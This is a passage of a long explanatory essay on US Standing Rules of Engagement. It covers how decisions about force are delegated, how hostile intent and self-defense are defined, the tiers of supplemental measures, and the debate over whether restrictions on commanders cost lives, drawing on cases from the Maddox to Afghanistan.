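# Standing rules of engagement as a way to delegate decisions about force

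## What rules of engagement are and why force decisions are delegated

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders that specify when, where, how and against whom a military may use force. Nearly every modern military issues them, for both invasions and relief missions. In the United States, the permanent baseline is the Standing Rules of Engagement (SROE), instruction CJCSI 3121.01B, which the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, issued in June 2005. It governs US operations abroad and the air and sea defense of the homeland, unless a competent authority supplements it. The core definitions and the principles of self-defense are public, but parts of the instruction are secret because an opponent would benefit from knowing exactly what would lead US forces to fire.

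Rules of engagement existed before the term did. At Bunker Hill in 1775, an American officer supposedly told his men to hold their fire until they could see the whites of the enemy's eyes. *Rules of Engagement* (Phillips 1993), a primer by a Canadian naval lawyer, counts that order as a classic rule of engagement and repeats another scholar's claim that the term dates only from Malta in the 1960s. The United States adopted a common set of rules even later. Hays Parks, a Marine colonel and one of the main writers on the subject, described US rules in 1979 as "in a state of disorganization only slightly short of anarchy." Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the Navy, then standardized the peacetime rules. His version already had a general statement on self-defense and a list of extra measures commanders could choose from. The first edition of the SROE followed in 1994.

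### Orders, not law

The US officially defines rules of engagement as directives from a "competent military authority" that set the circumstances and limits within which US forces will start or continue combat with "other forces encountered." The Army's legal handbook reprints this definition in its 2020 chapter *Rules of Engagement*. In Phillips's day, the Joint Chiefs' definition used "enemy forces" instead. The newer wording is better because the hard cases mostly arise before anyone knows whether the other side is an enemy.

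The law of armed conflict is separate from rules of engagement (ROE). It consists of treaties, such as the Geneva Conventions of 1949, and customary rules that bind states regardless of a commander's wishes. It protects civilians, prisoners and the wounded. The Conventions do not mention ROE, and ROE are not domestic law either, as a Cambridge University Press textbook chapter, also called *Rules of Engagement*, points out. An American service member who violates ROE is typically prosecuted for violating a lawful general order.

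In 1983, Captain Ashley Roach of the US Navy represented the relation between the law and rules of engagement (ROE) as one circle inside another. The outer circle holds everything the law permits, and the inner one holds everything the ROE permit. Commanders can shrink the inner circle, and often do, but they cannot extend it past the outer one, so no rule of engagement can make it lawful to kill a prisoner. Phillips uses the 1986 American air raid on Libya as an example of ROE that were narrower than the law. Political leaders did not want aircrew captured, so they allowed each aircraft only one pass over its target. A pilot who made a second pass would have disobeyed an order but would not, by that alone, have broken the law of war.

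Law, then, is one of three things that ROE express. The other two are national policy and the needs of the operation. The Army handbook and Phillips both divide the matter this way, and so do Trama, Ribeiro Mendonça and Vigliero (2020), in *Rules of Engagement*, a study from Argentina's joint staff college, so the division is not an American peculiarity. (Roach had a fourth element, diplomacy. Phillips thinks it is partly politics and partly international law.)

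Policy can restrict a commander more than the law does. Admiral Woodward, who led the British carrier group in the Falklands War of 1982, feared that London might make him wait for the enemy to fire first. Phillips believes the law would have allowed Woodward to fire first, but Britain wanted the world to see it as the wronged party, and that was a choice for politicians. Other restrictions serve more routine operational needs. A commander may withhold a particular weapon from subordinates, or tell a unit training abroad to use force only in self-defense. He may also want to avoid alarming an opponent into attacking in what it believes is self-defense.

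In practice the three overlap. Before the 1991 Gulf War, an Iraqi MiG-25 crossed six to ten miles into Saudi Arabia. Coalition fighters had locked on and were ready to shoot when it turned back. General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, reminded his operations officer that nobody wanted to start the war over a single aircraft, and told him to review the rules carefully. A pilot can judge whether the MiG is about to attack but is in no position to judge whether a war should start that week.

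### From the President to the individual soldier

Authority over the US rules begins with the President and the Secretary of Defense. The Secretary approves the SROE and can issue additional rules for a region or mission, which go out through the Chairman. The combatant commanders come next. They are four-star officers who each command all US forces in a region or function, and in operational matters they answer only to the Secretary and the President, as Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's War with the Rules of Engagement* explains. Their headquarters adapt the standing rules to the theater, and the commanders below them adapt the result to each task. The unit commander (such as the captain of a ship or of an infantry company) and the individual are at the bottom, and the individual may carry a summary of the rules on a pocket card. Just Security cites a count of up to nine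 levels below the SROE at which someone elaborates on the text.

Each level of command must keep its rules within those set by the level above. A subordinate commander may tighten the rules on his own authority, but if he tightens rules that the Secretary approved, he must notify the Secretary through the chain of command. Presumably the Pentagon requires this because excessive caution can get people killed. Military lawyers help draft the rules at every stage, but the Army handbook states that the commander, not the lawyer, is responsible for them.

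Coalitions complicate the delegation of force decisions. In 1991, Canadian CF-18 pilots over the Persian Gulf answered both to Ottawa, which set the Canadian forces' mission, and to American commanders, who directed their daily flying. US forces in a coalition may follow its rules of engagement to carry out the mission if the Secretary of Defense orders it. If those rules seem to conflict with the American view of self-defense, US units refer the question up their own chain of command and follow US rules until they get an answer.

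### Why not ask first?

Suppose a warship in a crowded gulf detects an aircraft heading toward it, the aircraft does not answer the radio, and the captain has about a minute to judge it. (The figure is illustrative, but at 500 knots an aircraft covers more than eight nautical miles in that time.) To refer the decision upward, the captain would have to describe the situation to a fleet headquarters, which would describe it to the combatant commander, who would describe it to Washington, and the answer would then have to travel back. The minute would run out before the first officer the captain reached had finished asking questions.

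Phillips argues that even with modern communications, nobody can guarantee instant contact with a given unit, and modern weapons are too fast for a unit to wait for high-level permission. No country has to absorb a crippling first attack before it responds. Its leaders must therefore write down beforehand what they expect their units to do.

A slower case shows that having more time does not necessarily mean the capital makes the decision. In August 1964 the destroyer USS Maddox was patrolling off North Vietnam, with special communications channels linking it to key commands. *Use of Naval Force in Crises*, a Stanford dissertation (Bouchard 1988), reconstructs the afternoon of 2 August. Maddox picked up three torpedo boats on radar at 3:00, closing fast. At 3:30 the ship went to battle stations and asked for air support. At 4:05 it fired three warning and ranging shots, and about three minutes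 later it opened fire on the boats at 9,000 yards, on the principle that a ship may shoot first at forces that show hostile intent. Although over an hour had passed since the radar contact, the decision to fire was still made locally. President Johnson decided other things, such as whether to retaliate and whether to continue the patrol, but by the time he approved an order sending Maddox back into the gulf, the fleet commander had already given it.

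Speed is one reason to delegate decisions about force. Another, Bouchard argues, is that direct control from the top breaks down in all but small and simple operations, because information arrives faster than leaders can digest it. They then focus on a few aspects of the operation, which may not be the dangerous ones. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy wanted close control of the Navy. He ordered the boarding of one freighter, the Marucla, but did not control how the Navy carried it out, and he directed none of the hunting of Soviet submarines, which was much more dangerous.

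Bouchard therefore treats ROE as a form of indirect control. Leaders who cannot make each decision can still shape all of them in advance, loosely with general guidance or tightly with detailed conditions. If the rules are too tight, the commander on the scene cannot adapt. Bouchard concludes that the best level of control lies somewhere between absolute control and absolute autonomy, which is little help to someone drafting a rule, and that finding that level is one of the standing tensions of crisis management.

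Delegation also carries the risk that leaders will order an operation without understanding everything their commanders are already authorized to do. A commander may then take what Bouchard calls an unanticipated authorized action, one that his orders plainly allow but that nobody in the capital foresaw. The opponent, knowing that modern leaders can talk to their ships, may well take it for a deliberate signal. Vague orders make such surprises more likely, but they can happen even under clear orders, because whoever writes a rule in peacetime cannot foresee every situation in which someone will apply it.

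### Missed threats and false alarms

Handing the decision to the captain doesn't settle how sure he must be that the aircraft is hostile before he fires. Holding fire on an aircraft that then attacks is a missed threat, and firing on a harmless one is a false alarm.

*Rules of Engagement for Land Forces* (Martins 1994), a thesis by a US Army lawyer, describes the same two dangers for troops on the ground, who may respond tentatively to an attack or strike out too aggressively and harm innocents. Martins's example of a tentative response is Beirut in October 1983, where Marine sentries with contradictory rules did not shoot at a truck bomb that then killed 241 Marines and sailors. His example of excessive aggression is a death in Somalia in February 1993. Specialist James Mowris was chasing a man who had run from Mowris's platoon, and fired what he later called a warning shot into the dirt.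 The man, Osman Asir, died. A court-martial convicted Mowris of negligent homicide, but the officer who had convened it later set the conviction aside.

The standard examples at sea are USS Stark and USS Vincennes, and Phillips describes the commander's problem as finding the middle ground between them. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft attacked the Stark in the Persian Gulf, and the frigate did not fire in its own defense. In July 1988 the cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in the same waters. The Royal Australian Air Force's *Shoot, Don't Shoot* (2021) is dedicated to the 290 people aboard that airliner, Iran Air 655, and to the 26 aboard Eagle Flight, a pair of US Army helicopters that American fighters shot down by mistake over Iraq in 1994. The dedication also honors the crew in the Vincennes's combat information center and the Marine unit from Beirut, and expresses the hope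 that nobody is ever put in their position again.

No rule can avoid both errors, because attackers and harmless strangers can look alike. An airliner off its expected track and a bomber on its way in may both fly toward the ship and ignore the radio. Any rule has to set how suspicious an aircraft must seem before the ship may fire, and some attackers will fall below that threshold while some harmless aircraft will exceed it.

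Suppose a hypothetical fleet meets 1,000 ambiguous aircraft over several years, of which 10 are attackers. Under a strict rule, captains fire on 60 percent of the attackers and 1 percent of the harmless aircraft, resulting in 4 missed threats and about 10 false alarms. Under a relaxed rule, they fire on 90 percent of the attackers and 5 percent of the harmless aircraft. Missed threats fall to 1, but false alarms rise to about 50 because nearly all the aircraft are harmless. Whether the trade-off is worth it depends on how many people are aboard the ships and the aircraft, and on how common attackers are. In a shooting war, the relaxed rule might be plainly right. The law of armed conflict does not determine which rule is better, which is one reason the rules have to include policy.

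Reducing one error usually increases the other, but not always. Better sensors or a longer look can reduce both at once by making attackers easier to tell apart from everyone else. Training can too, which is Martins's main argument. He thinks that written rules have their effect mostly before the shooting starts, and that under fire soldiers do what they have practiced. Both of his cases partly support him. The Beirut sentries had contradictory rules, and Mowris's platoon had never trained on the written ones, so some of the harm came from confusion rather than from the threshold for firing. But a captain with one minute left can't retrain his crew, replace his radar or take a longer look, so a rule that makes him quicker to shoot at attackers also makes him quicker to shoot at everyone else.

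The Gulf record fits this pattern. After the Stark attack, the United States revised its rules there to clarify a captain's authority to act against hostile intent, as Parks recounted in a 1989 article for the U.S. Naval Institute. The Vincennes fired on the airliner less than fourteen months after the Stark was hit. But every captain in the Gulf also had the Stark in mind, and *Naval Rules of Engagement* (Hayes 1989), a RAND study by a naval officer, found that perceptions count as much as actions in a commander's decision to use force. These two incidents alone cannot show how much of the decision to fire was due to the new wording and how much to the memory of the attack.

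The dispute over the American rules is largely about how much freedom commanders should have to use force, and who should set that limit. Defenders of the official design think it strikes about the right balance by combining standing permissions, a right of unit self-defense that no mission restriction removes, and a short list of decisions reserved for senior leaders. Others believe the rules restrict commanders too much. Parks made this complaint for years, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put it more bluntly in 2025, when he promised the country's assembled generals and admirals an end to "stupid rules of engagement." In *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?*, Corn worries instead that the self-defense trigger is too broad and lets units use force too readily, and he calls for a recalibration of the standing rules.

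## The official design: standing permissions, a right of self-defense and reserved measures

The American rules separate force used in self-defense from force used to accomplish a mission. A captain always has authority to defend his ship, whatever his orders. His superiors grant his authority to use force for the mission, and they can narrow it or withhold parts of it. The case for the design is that this division lets a President keep control of the politics without leaving a crew defenseless while it waits for permission.

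In August 2023 the Department of Defense (2023) released a 140-page copy of the 2005 instruction to John Greenewald, who runs The Black Vault, an online archive of government records. Pentagon reviewers blacked out most of the operational detail, including nearly every numbered measure. Enclosure A, which contains the definitions and the self-defense rules, is complete except for its appendix. The Joint Staff had left Enclosure A unclassified from the start so that commanders could use it to work out common rules with allies.

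### What counts as hostile

A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other designated persons or property. Force used directly to stop or hinder US forces in their mission also counts, including when the mission is to recover American personnel or vital government property. The maritime rules show how far this reaches. If a foreign crew uses force to disrupt the recovery of certain US property at sea, that is a hostile act, even if nobody has fired at the American ship. (The same pages give the commander steps well short of shooting, such as telling the foreign crew by radio that the property is American and asking them to keep clear.)

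Hostile intent is the threat of imminent use of force against the same people and things. The definition's second sentence covers threats of force to impede the mission, but omits the word "imminent". The drafters may not have meant anything by the omission. Read literally, though, the sentence would let a unit treat a threat to its mission as hostile intent without considering how soon anyone might carry it out.

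Whether force is imminent depends on all the facts known to US forces at the time, and a unit at any level of command may make the judgment. The definition adds that imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous." The best argument for that wording is that it lets a commander act while a warning might still work. Suppose the crew of a patrol boat needs ten minutes to prepare an anti-ship missile. If the captain of the targeted ship had to wait until the attack was immediate, he could act only in the last few seconds, when he would probably have no way to stop it. But the wording doesn't limit how far off an attack can be and still count as imminent, which is one reason legal critics such as Corn consider the definition too broad.

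The same instruction defines "imminent" more narrowly in its rules for counterdrug missions abroad, where it means that all available facts indicate that drug activity or related hostile action is about to occur. The two definitions don't contradict each other, because the narrower one applies to when American personnel should stay away from a drug raid, not when they may fire. Still, the drafters evidently knew how to write a narrower definition and chose the wider one for self-defense.

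The sea and air rules tell commanders to use their best judgment about hostile intent, drawing on intelligence, political and military circumstances and technological capabilities. Both warn that no list of actions will define hostile intent in every case. Examples follow, but the reviewers removed nearly all of them. The remaining text in the air rules is mostly a list of innocent explanations to consider before firing: the aircraft may be civilian, in distress, lost or hijacked, or its pilot may be trying to defect. When feasible, US aircraft should intercept an unidentified aircraft to get a look at it, taking every precaution against startling the people aboard. Interception will often not be feasible for a captain with one minute to decide, because no fighter will be in the right place.

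### How much force, and until when

A unit facing a hostile act or hostile intent may use all necessary means available. If time and circumstances permit, it should first warn the other side and give it a chance to withdraw or stop, though the Army handbook's chapter *Rules of Engagement* states explicitly that this is not required.

Under the SROE, necessity exists as soon as someone commits a hostile act or demonstrates hostile intent, and it lasts as long as that conduct does. This differs from ordinary use, in which force is necessary only if nothing milder would do. A captain therefore doesn't have to show that he tried everything else, but he does have to stop firing in self-defense when the conduct ends.

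The proportionality rule also gives the defender some latitude. The response should be strong enough to be decisive, and it may exceed the attack in means and intensity. A destroyer under machine-gun fire from a small boat can presumably fire back with its main gun. But the nature, duration and scope of the force should not exceed what the defense requires, so the destroyer can't then shell the boat's home port. The drafters warned against confusing this test with efforts to limit civilian damage during an offensive.

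Similarly, a unit may pursue and engage its attackers only if they continue to commit hostile acts or demonstrate hostile intent. A boat that fires and then flees has presumably stopped doing both, although a captain might reasonably suspect that it is turning to attack again. Punishing the attack afterward is a separate decision that requires a different authority. These decisions were already divided this way in 1964, when the Maddox fired on the torpedo boats and President Johnson decided whether to retaliate.

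### Who may defend whom

In general, the further the person in danger is from the unit, the more senior the official who must authorize the defense.

Unit commanders always retain both the right and the obligation of unit self-defense, which also covers other US forces in the vicinity. A captain who could have stopped an attack on his ship and did nothing has therefore failed in a duty. Nobody may interpret an international agreement, such as a treaty on the status of US troops in a host country, as limiting unit self-defense.

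The right of individual self-defense is weaker than that of unit self-defense. Service members may defend themselves unless their unit commander directs otherwise, because the rules treat individual self-defense within a unit as a subset of the unit's self-defense. A captain can therefore forbid his gunners to fire without his order, even if they feel threatened. According to *Rules of Engagement*, the 2005 edition of the rules merged two earlier definitions to make clear that individual self-defense isn't absolute. This limit seems sensible on a warship, where one nervous gunner could commit the whole ship to a fight, but a soldier alone at a checkpoint may disagree with it.

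National self-defense covers the United States, its forces and, in certain circumstances, American citizens, their property and American commercial assets. Unit commanders may exercise it only as an appendix authorizes, and the reviewers redacted the conditions. The maritime rules partly show how it works in emergencies, when Americans at sea are in danger and a commander lacks the time or communications to consult higher authority. The commander must determine whether there is hostile intent, exactly where the incident is happening, and what authority a foreign state may lawfully exercise there. When appropriate, he should also try to ask the foreign forces why they are acting. These steps matter because a foreign patrol that stops an American yacht may be robbing it or lawfully arresting a smuggler, and US policy is to let foreign forces use reasonable force in a lawful arrest.

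Only the President or the Secretary of Defense may authorize collective self-defense, the defense of designated foreign forces or foreign nationals and their property. This kind of self-defense is the most likely to draw the United States into another country's conflict. The ship's commander may make the decision in two cases. US warships must repress piracy against vessels of any flag, and a commander who helps a victim of pirates may defend that vessel as if it were part of his unit. He may also defend a vessel he is rescuing from the perils of the sea, but he may not use this authority to interfere with a coastal state's legitimate policing.

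### From conduct to status

Once the appropriate authority declares a force hostile, US units may engage its members without seeing a hostile act or hostile intent. In the Army handbook's phrase, the basis for firing shifts "from conduct to status." Units still may not attack anyone who is surrendering or too wounded or sick to fight.

A declaration makes the captain's job easier because he no longer has to guess what the crew of an approaching boat intends, though he still has to know whose boat it is. That may be fairly simple with a uniformed navy, but the definition also covers terrorists and paramilitary and civilian forces, who may look like everyone else in the harbor. Because a single declaration gives standing permission to every unit it reaches, there is good reason to let only a few people make one. According to the handbook, the authority is limited, but the paragraph naming who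 holds it is secret, so the public can't check how few people have it.

### The numbered measures

Supplemental measures adapt the rules to a particular mission. They mostly concern mission accomplishment, though a unit commander may also use them to limit individual self-defense. The instruction sorts the general list by who may approve each measure, and the released text has a few examples.

| Numbers | Who may approve | Usual effect | Readable example |
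|---|---|---|---|
| 001–099 | Secretary of Defense | Permits | 009: protect and evacuate designated citizens of third countries |
| 100–199 | Combatant commander, unless the Secretary withholds the power | Permits | 110: use riot control agents |
| 200 upward | Subordinate commanders, unless a higher authority withholds the power | Restricts | 257: stay a set distance from a coast |

A weapon or tactic covered by a reserved measure is off limits until the Secretary or the combatant commander approves the measure. A measure numbered 200 or above restricts something that is otherwise allowed. *Rules of Engagement* describes all of these higher-numbered measures as restrictive, which is slightly too simple, because a commander may also use a measure to expressly authorize an action when someone wants clarity.

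The reserved list is short, with about fifty measures at most, because numbers 024 to 099 and 130 to 199 are spares in the Department of Defense text. The Joint Staff wrote further reservations into the body of the rules. Within the department, only the Secretary may approve maritime interception operations, in which warships stop and search other vessels. He must also approve offensive information operations that would affect foreign safety or navigation devices in peacetime, and the use of e-mail or web pages in psychological operations.

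Thus a commander may sink an attacking boat on his own judgment but needs the Secretary of Defense's approval to send a propaganda e-mail. This is probably the best illustration of the design's logic, though it sounds absurd. The commander has no time to consult Washington about the boat, and if he has read the situation correctly, Washington is unlikely to have wanted a different decision. There is time to seek approval for the e-mail, and the officer who wants to send it is badly placed to judge its diplomatic effects. As far as the readable entries show, the Secretary reserves decisions more for their political consequences than for how many people an action might kill.

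The document's own numbers don't quite agree. The cover pages describe 001–099 as requiring the Secretary's approval and put 100–599 together as measures with which commanders limit force. The enclosure on supplemental measures starts the subordinate commanders' range at 200 and ends it at 699, and the enclosure on planning reserves everything from 001 to 199. The different end points may have a simple explanation, since the 600s belong to space operations and were still empty. The conflict over 100–199 is more serious. An officer who read only the cover could take measure 110 for an optional limit on riot control agents, when in fact he needs his combatant commander's permission to use them. The headings above the measures themselves settle the matter in favor of three tiers. (There are other loose ends. The instruction cancels CJCSI 3123.01B, then lists the 3123.01 series, on navigation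 procedures if Cuba attacks US ships or aircraft, among its current references.)

### Permitted or forbidden by default

The SROE are permissive about actions they don't mention. Commanders may use any lawful weapon or tactic available to accomplish the mission unless a higher authority has reserved it or an approved measure restricts it. The argument for this is that nobody drafting rules in Washington can list everything a unit might need to do. If every omission were a prohibition, a commander would have to ask permission for each unlisted action, and he would discover most of the omissions only when he needed to act.

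The permission lets a commander choose how to carry out his mission, but not change the mission itself. The commander of a destroyer on a peacetime patrol, with no orders to attack anyone, may use any lawful tactics for patrolling. Unless someone changes his orders, he may fire at boats only in self-defense.

The boundary between mission and self-defense isn't entirely firm either. The Army handbook warns lawyers that it can vary with the level of command and the situation on the ground. The definition of a hostile act also includes force used to impede the mission. If Washington gives a ship a more intrusive mission, more people will have reason to obstruct it, and the ship can treat more of what they do as grounds for self-defense.

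The second half of the same instruction, the Standing Rules for the Use of Force (SRUF), has the opposite default, so troops need the Secretary's approval for any weapon or tactic the rules do not already approve. The SRUF cover most military work inside the United States, such as helping the police during civil disturbances. They also cover guard duty at US military installations anywhere in the world. Force is normally a last resort, and troops should use the minimum necessary. They may use deadly force only when lesser means have failed or would not be reasonable, and then only for listed purposes, such as stopping an imminent threat of death or serious injury or preventing the theft of a nuclear weapon.

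These limits are stricter than American law requires. The Domestic Operational Law Handbook's *Rules for the Use of Force for Federal Forces* (2011) explains that federal courts have generally asked only whether deadly force was reasonably necessary. They have not required minimum force or that a feasible milder alternative be tried first. The military chose the stricter rule as policy, and there are reasons to think this was right. The people the troops face have constitutional rights against the government, and most are not enemies. The handbook adds that most service members have had little training for close confrontations with civilians. For missions with a real risk of armed resistance, however, it advises lawyers to consider whether the standing rules are adequate or whether to request others.

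Both rulebooks state in identical words that unit commanders retain the right and obligation of unit self-defense. Before anyone may kill in unit self-defense, the domestic rules also require a reasonable belief that someone poses an imminent threat of death or serious bodily harm.

International missions often start from a grant of authority as well. *Rules of Engagement* cites Haiti, Bosnia and Libya as operations in which Security Council resolutions set out the scope of the force authorized. NATO's rules are usually described as a list of what the alliance's governing council has approved, although member states differ on how to treat actions that are not on it. An American unit that joins a multinational force and follows its rules may therefore need approval for a tactic it could previously use because nobody had forbidden it.

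### Reporting restrictions to the Secretary

A commander must request any authority beyond what the rules give him, but he can tighten rules the Secretary approved and only has to report the change. In urgent cases, the report goes to the Secretary and the Chairman at the same time.

It makes sense to require commanders to report restrictions rather than get approval for them. A commander who needed approval might have to run a risk he had already recognized while he waited. If nobody reported restrictions, each headquarters could tighten the rules a little, and the Secretary might never learn that sailors at the bottom of the chain of command were working under much tighter rules than he had approved. Combatant commanders must also report the supplemental measures they adopt without needing the Secretary's approval.

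The duty to report restrictions to the Secretary of Defense works only when someone recognizes a restriction. The Domestic Operational Law Handbook warns lawyers about training that adds steps and so tightens the rules in practice, sometimes because the lawyer has misunderstood the law or is uncomfortable with it. If an instructor teaches troops always to shout a warning first, they may come to treat that as a rule, but the instructor has probably never thought of it as something to report.

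### How the editions changed

Admiral Hayward's standardized rules covered the Navy in peacetime. Later in the 1980s, the Joint Chiefs issued similar peacetime rules for all the services. The 1994 edition changed "peacetime" to "standing", which fits better because the rules apply in every kind of operation and remain in effect until rescinded. A revision followed in January 2000.

The June 2005 edition made larger changes. It brought the rules for using force at home into the same instruction, replacing guidance scattered across several documents, including an instruction on counterdrug work and a civil disturbance plan called Garden Plot. It reflected the creation of a combatant command for North America and a reorganization of the commands for space and nuclear forces. It also dropped the separate enclosure for the combatant commanders' regional rules, so commanders now add to the standing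 rules through supplemental measures. The merged definition of self-defense also dates from this edition.

The Joint Staff marked the released copy as current in June 2008, and its list of January 2026 still shows the 2005 edition. That edition, the third, has lasted more than twenty years, while the first two lasted about five years each. Defenders can reasonably credit the layered design, which lets commanders add or remove measures for a particular mission without changing the base rules. But a document can also last because nobody wants the trouble of revising it, and the empty pages for space measures in the released copy suggest that the drafters expected to return to it.

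### One boat and the people who decide about it

Suppose a US destroyer is patrolling international waters near a strait in peacetime, and nobody has declared any force hostile. The fleet commander has barred the ship from using its main gun to carry out the patrol's mission. A fast boat with a machine gun on its bow leaves a cluster of fishing boats four miles away and heads for the destroyer at 35 knots. It will arrive in just under seven minutes.

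A gunner at the rail has the right to defend himself, but the captain is entitled to make the gun crews wait for his order, and he has done so. The captain has time to give a warning, so he should. If the boat keeps coming and a man aboard takes hold of its machine gun, the captain may conclude that this is hostile intent and fire without asking anyone. He may even use the main gun, because the fleet commander's restriction applies to the mission, not to the defense of the ship. If the man turns out to have been a frightened fisherman, the captain's superiors will judge him by what he knew at the time. If the boat turns away at 800 yards and shows no sign of coming back, the captain must hold his fire.

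The fleet commander may add restrictions for the rest of the patrol, such as a minimum distance from the coast, but must report any that tighten rules the Secretary approved. He can't order the captain not to defend the ship. The combatant commander can approve the use of tear gas against the next crowd of small boats, but the Secretary has to approve stopping and searching the fishing boats for weapons as part of a maritime interception operation.

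Now suppose the boat passes the destroyer and opens fire on a tanker from a friendly country. The decision is as urgent as before, but it's also political. Unless the President or the Secretary has already authorized the defense of such ships, the captain has no general authority to protect the tanker, although he could still defend his own ship. If the attackers are pirates, however, he has an obligation to act. Pirates and a government-backed militia could look much the same from the bridge, and the captain may have to decide which they are during the attack. Under the design, leaders can address this problem by designating friendly shipping for protection beforehand, but only if they see the danger coming.

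In an American port, the domestic rules would apply to the same boat. Sailors could fire warning shots to protect the ship, but only over water, with a clear line of fire, and from a rifle or crew-served weapon. They would need certification in an approved training program, direction from a competent authority, and no other reasonable way to learn what the boat's crew intended without adding to the danger. If Washington had declared the boat's navy hostile, the captain could fire at four miles without a warning or any sign of hostile intent, provided he had correctly identified the boat as part of that navy.

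## The case for fewer restrictions on commanders

Formally, the destroyer's captain has all the authority he needs to deal with the boat. People who want fewer restrictions worry that the headquarters between Washington and the ship will narrow that authority. Each one can add a rule, and the staff officer who adds it won't be aboard if the rule turns out to be wrong. The captain then spends part of the minute he has wondering how an investigator would judge the shot. If he asks for permission instead, he is asking someone who sees less than he does, and the boat may reach the ship before he gets an answer.

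Hegseth has made this argument more loudly than anyone. At Quantico, Virginia, on 30 September 2025, he told generals and admirals he wanted "just common sense, maximum lethality and authority for warfighters." On 2 March 2026, in the first days of the war with Iran, he promised the war would have "no stupid rules of engagement." The Washington Examiner's *‘No stupid rules of engagement’ for US when it comes to war* (2026) quotes him as adding, "We fight to win, and we don't waste time or lives."

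Officers were saying similar things long before him. Hays Parks did for years, and so did some veterans of Afghanistan. *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy* (Felter and Shapiro 2017) quotes a senior British sergeant in Helmand Province: "we have got people shooting us and we are not allowed to shoot back." The sergeant also thought that too many civilians had died before the rules tightened. Others fear that habits of restraint from counterinsurgency, which go beyond what the law requires, will make troops hesitate and get them killed in a future war with a major power. An article in War on the Rocks reports this fear but disagrees with it.

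People who argue for fewer restrictions usually treat three claims as one: the standing rules are too strict, the rules commanders add for a particular mission are too strict, and the people who can approve force are too far from the fight. Each claim needs its own test, because an officer could be happy with every written rule and still object to waiting for a colonel to apply it.

### The standing rules

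The complaint is weakest against the SROE, which are permissive by default and never make a commander ask before he defends his unit.

In Afghanistan, the SROE were in one respect looser than the rules of the NATO-led International Security Assistance Force (ISAF). ISAF's rules covered troops from all its member nations, but American troops could also rely on the SROE. *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2010), a study by a small team led from Harvard University and supported by the American commanders, describes how this affected troops who saw hostile intent but were not in immediate danger. Troops from other nations had to use ISAF's rules and first confirm that a strike raised no concerns about harm to civilians or their property. Americans could call the strike self-defense and skip some of those steps, because the SROE define "imminent" so broadly.

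Hegseth doesn't seem to have rewritten the standing rules. The 2005 edition was still current in January 2026, more than three months after the Quantico speech, though he may have approved secret supplemental measures since then.

### Rules added for a mission

The complaint about mission rules is better supported, and most of the public evidence comes from Afghanistan. On 2 July 2009, General Stanley McChrystal, who had just taken command of ISAF, issued a tactical directive. A tactical directive is a commander's guidance on how to use the authority that the ROE already give, and unlike the ROE, it isn't legally binding. In particular, McChrystal told leaders to limit air strikes on houses. According to the Los Angeles Times (2009), he did not restrict self-defense but ordered units to break off some fights with the Taliban when civilians were in danger. He admitted that such restraint "entails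 risk to our troops", but argued that turning the population against ISAF would be riskier.

A Harvard-led team with a core of four people visited Afghanistan in February and April 2010 to see how this was working. They interviewed troops and commanders and analyzed ISAF's casualty records, but they could not poll soldiers systematically, and they described some of their data as poor or nonexistent. Most troops they met understood what McChrystal wanted, but many did not know what he had written. Village elders supported one unit's plan to attack a compound that insurgents had occupied, and had phoned the owners to check that they had left. The unit went ahead with the attack even though it believed, wrongly, that the directive prohibited it.

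Mid-level commanders also added their own limits. An air commander gave his crews five questions to consider before releasing a weapon, and some crews found his list more restrictive than the directive. When ISAF stopped ground troops from firing warning shots, airmen at first thought the order covered them too. Officers at ISAF's southern command believed the order had increased civilian casualties, because it removed a step between waving at a driver and shooting him.

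The SROE make it easy for restrictions to accumulate in this way, because a commander can tighten the rules without asking. General David Petraeus, who replaced McChrystal in the summer of 2010, issued a directive that forbade subordinate commanders to restrict his guidance further without his approval, according to the portion that the International Committee of the Red Cross reproduces. Petraeus did not oppose restraint, so his order is good evidence that the critics had found a real problem.

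The guidance also kept changing. ISAF's commanders issued versions of the directive in June 2007, September 2008, December 2008, July 2009 and August 2010, and ISAF (2011) announced another in November 2011. The Harvard-led team thought that headquarters had been reacting to the lessons of the latest bad incident, and that troops struggled to keep up with the many documents that resulted.

But soldiers also blamed the directive for problems it had not caused. In a firefight at Ganjgal on 8 September 2009, troops who received no air support believed the directive was the reason. An Army investigation found a breakdown in communications at the unit's higher headquarters, and the directive specifically permitted force in such a situation. A count of complaints about the rules will therefore include some failures that better rules would not have fixed.

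### Approval from above

An Army Ranger officer gave Felter and Shapiro an example of the problem with requiring approval from a distance. A company in his battalion came under fire from a two-story compound with thick walls, and one Ranger was seriously wounded. The platoon tried grenades, machine guns and shoulder-fired rockets without success. It asked for permission to have a helicopter fire a missile, but someone higher up refused and told the Rangers to withdraw. The officer said refusals like this were the hardest to explain to his men.

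The 2010 study describes similar problems. One Army brigade required an officer ranked major or higher to approve every bomb and missile launched from the air, although ground commanders formally had the authority to decide. When the team pressed soldiers and Marines for specifics, most talked about delay. They generally expected air support to come but doubted it would arrive in time.

Higher-ranking officers did not always understand a fight better than their subordinates. In one fight, several 500-pound bombs had already failed, so a controller on the ground asked an aircrew whether they had a 2,000-pound bomb. Staff watching in the operations center cheered. The operations officer, who hadn't been following the fight closely, thought everyone was getting carried away and told the controller to use a 500-pound bomb.

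These are anecdotes, and the people who told them had reason to remember the refusals. But the argument for delegating approval doesn't depend on caring less about civilians. In the Baghdad district of Sadr City in 2008, American commanders gave control to the lowest headquarters that could handle the mission, while senior headquarters supplied surveillance and oversight. The study presents this as a better model than the centralization in Afghanistan, even though civilian deaths were at least as sensitive in Baghdad.

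The clearest recent test of delegation was the two-month campaign against the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, in the spring of 2025. Lieutenant General Alex Grynkewich, then director of operations for the Joint Staff, said that the President had delegated authority through Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to the operational commander, which let US forces strike at a faster tempo than under the previous administration. That is plausible, but he also said that they could attack a much broader set of targets. The rules became looser at the same time as approval moved down to the commander, and his account doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. The tempo of strikes also doesn't measure how many American lives the delegation saved.

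### Whether restraint costs soldiers' lives

The effect of McChrystal's campaign on civilians is fairly well documented. Felter, a retired Special Forces colonel, and Shapiro, a Princeton political scientist, used ISAF's own records of fighting and civilian casualties. ISAF killed or wounded about 40 civilians for every 1,000 combat incidents before the directive and about 20 afterward. The insurgents' figure stayed near 150.

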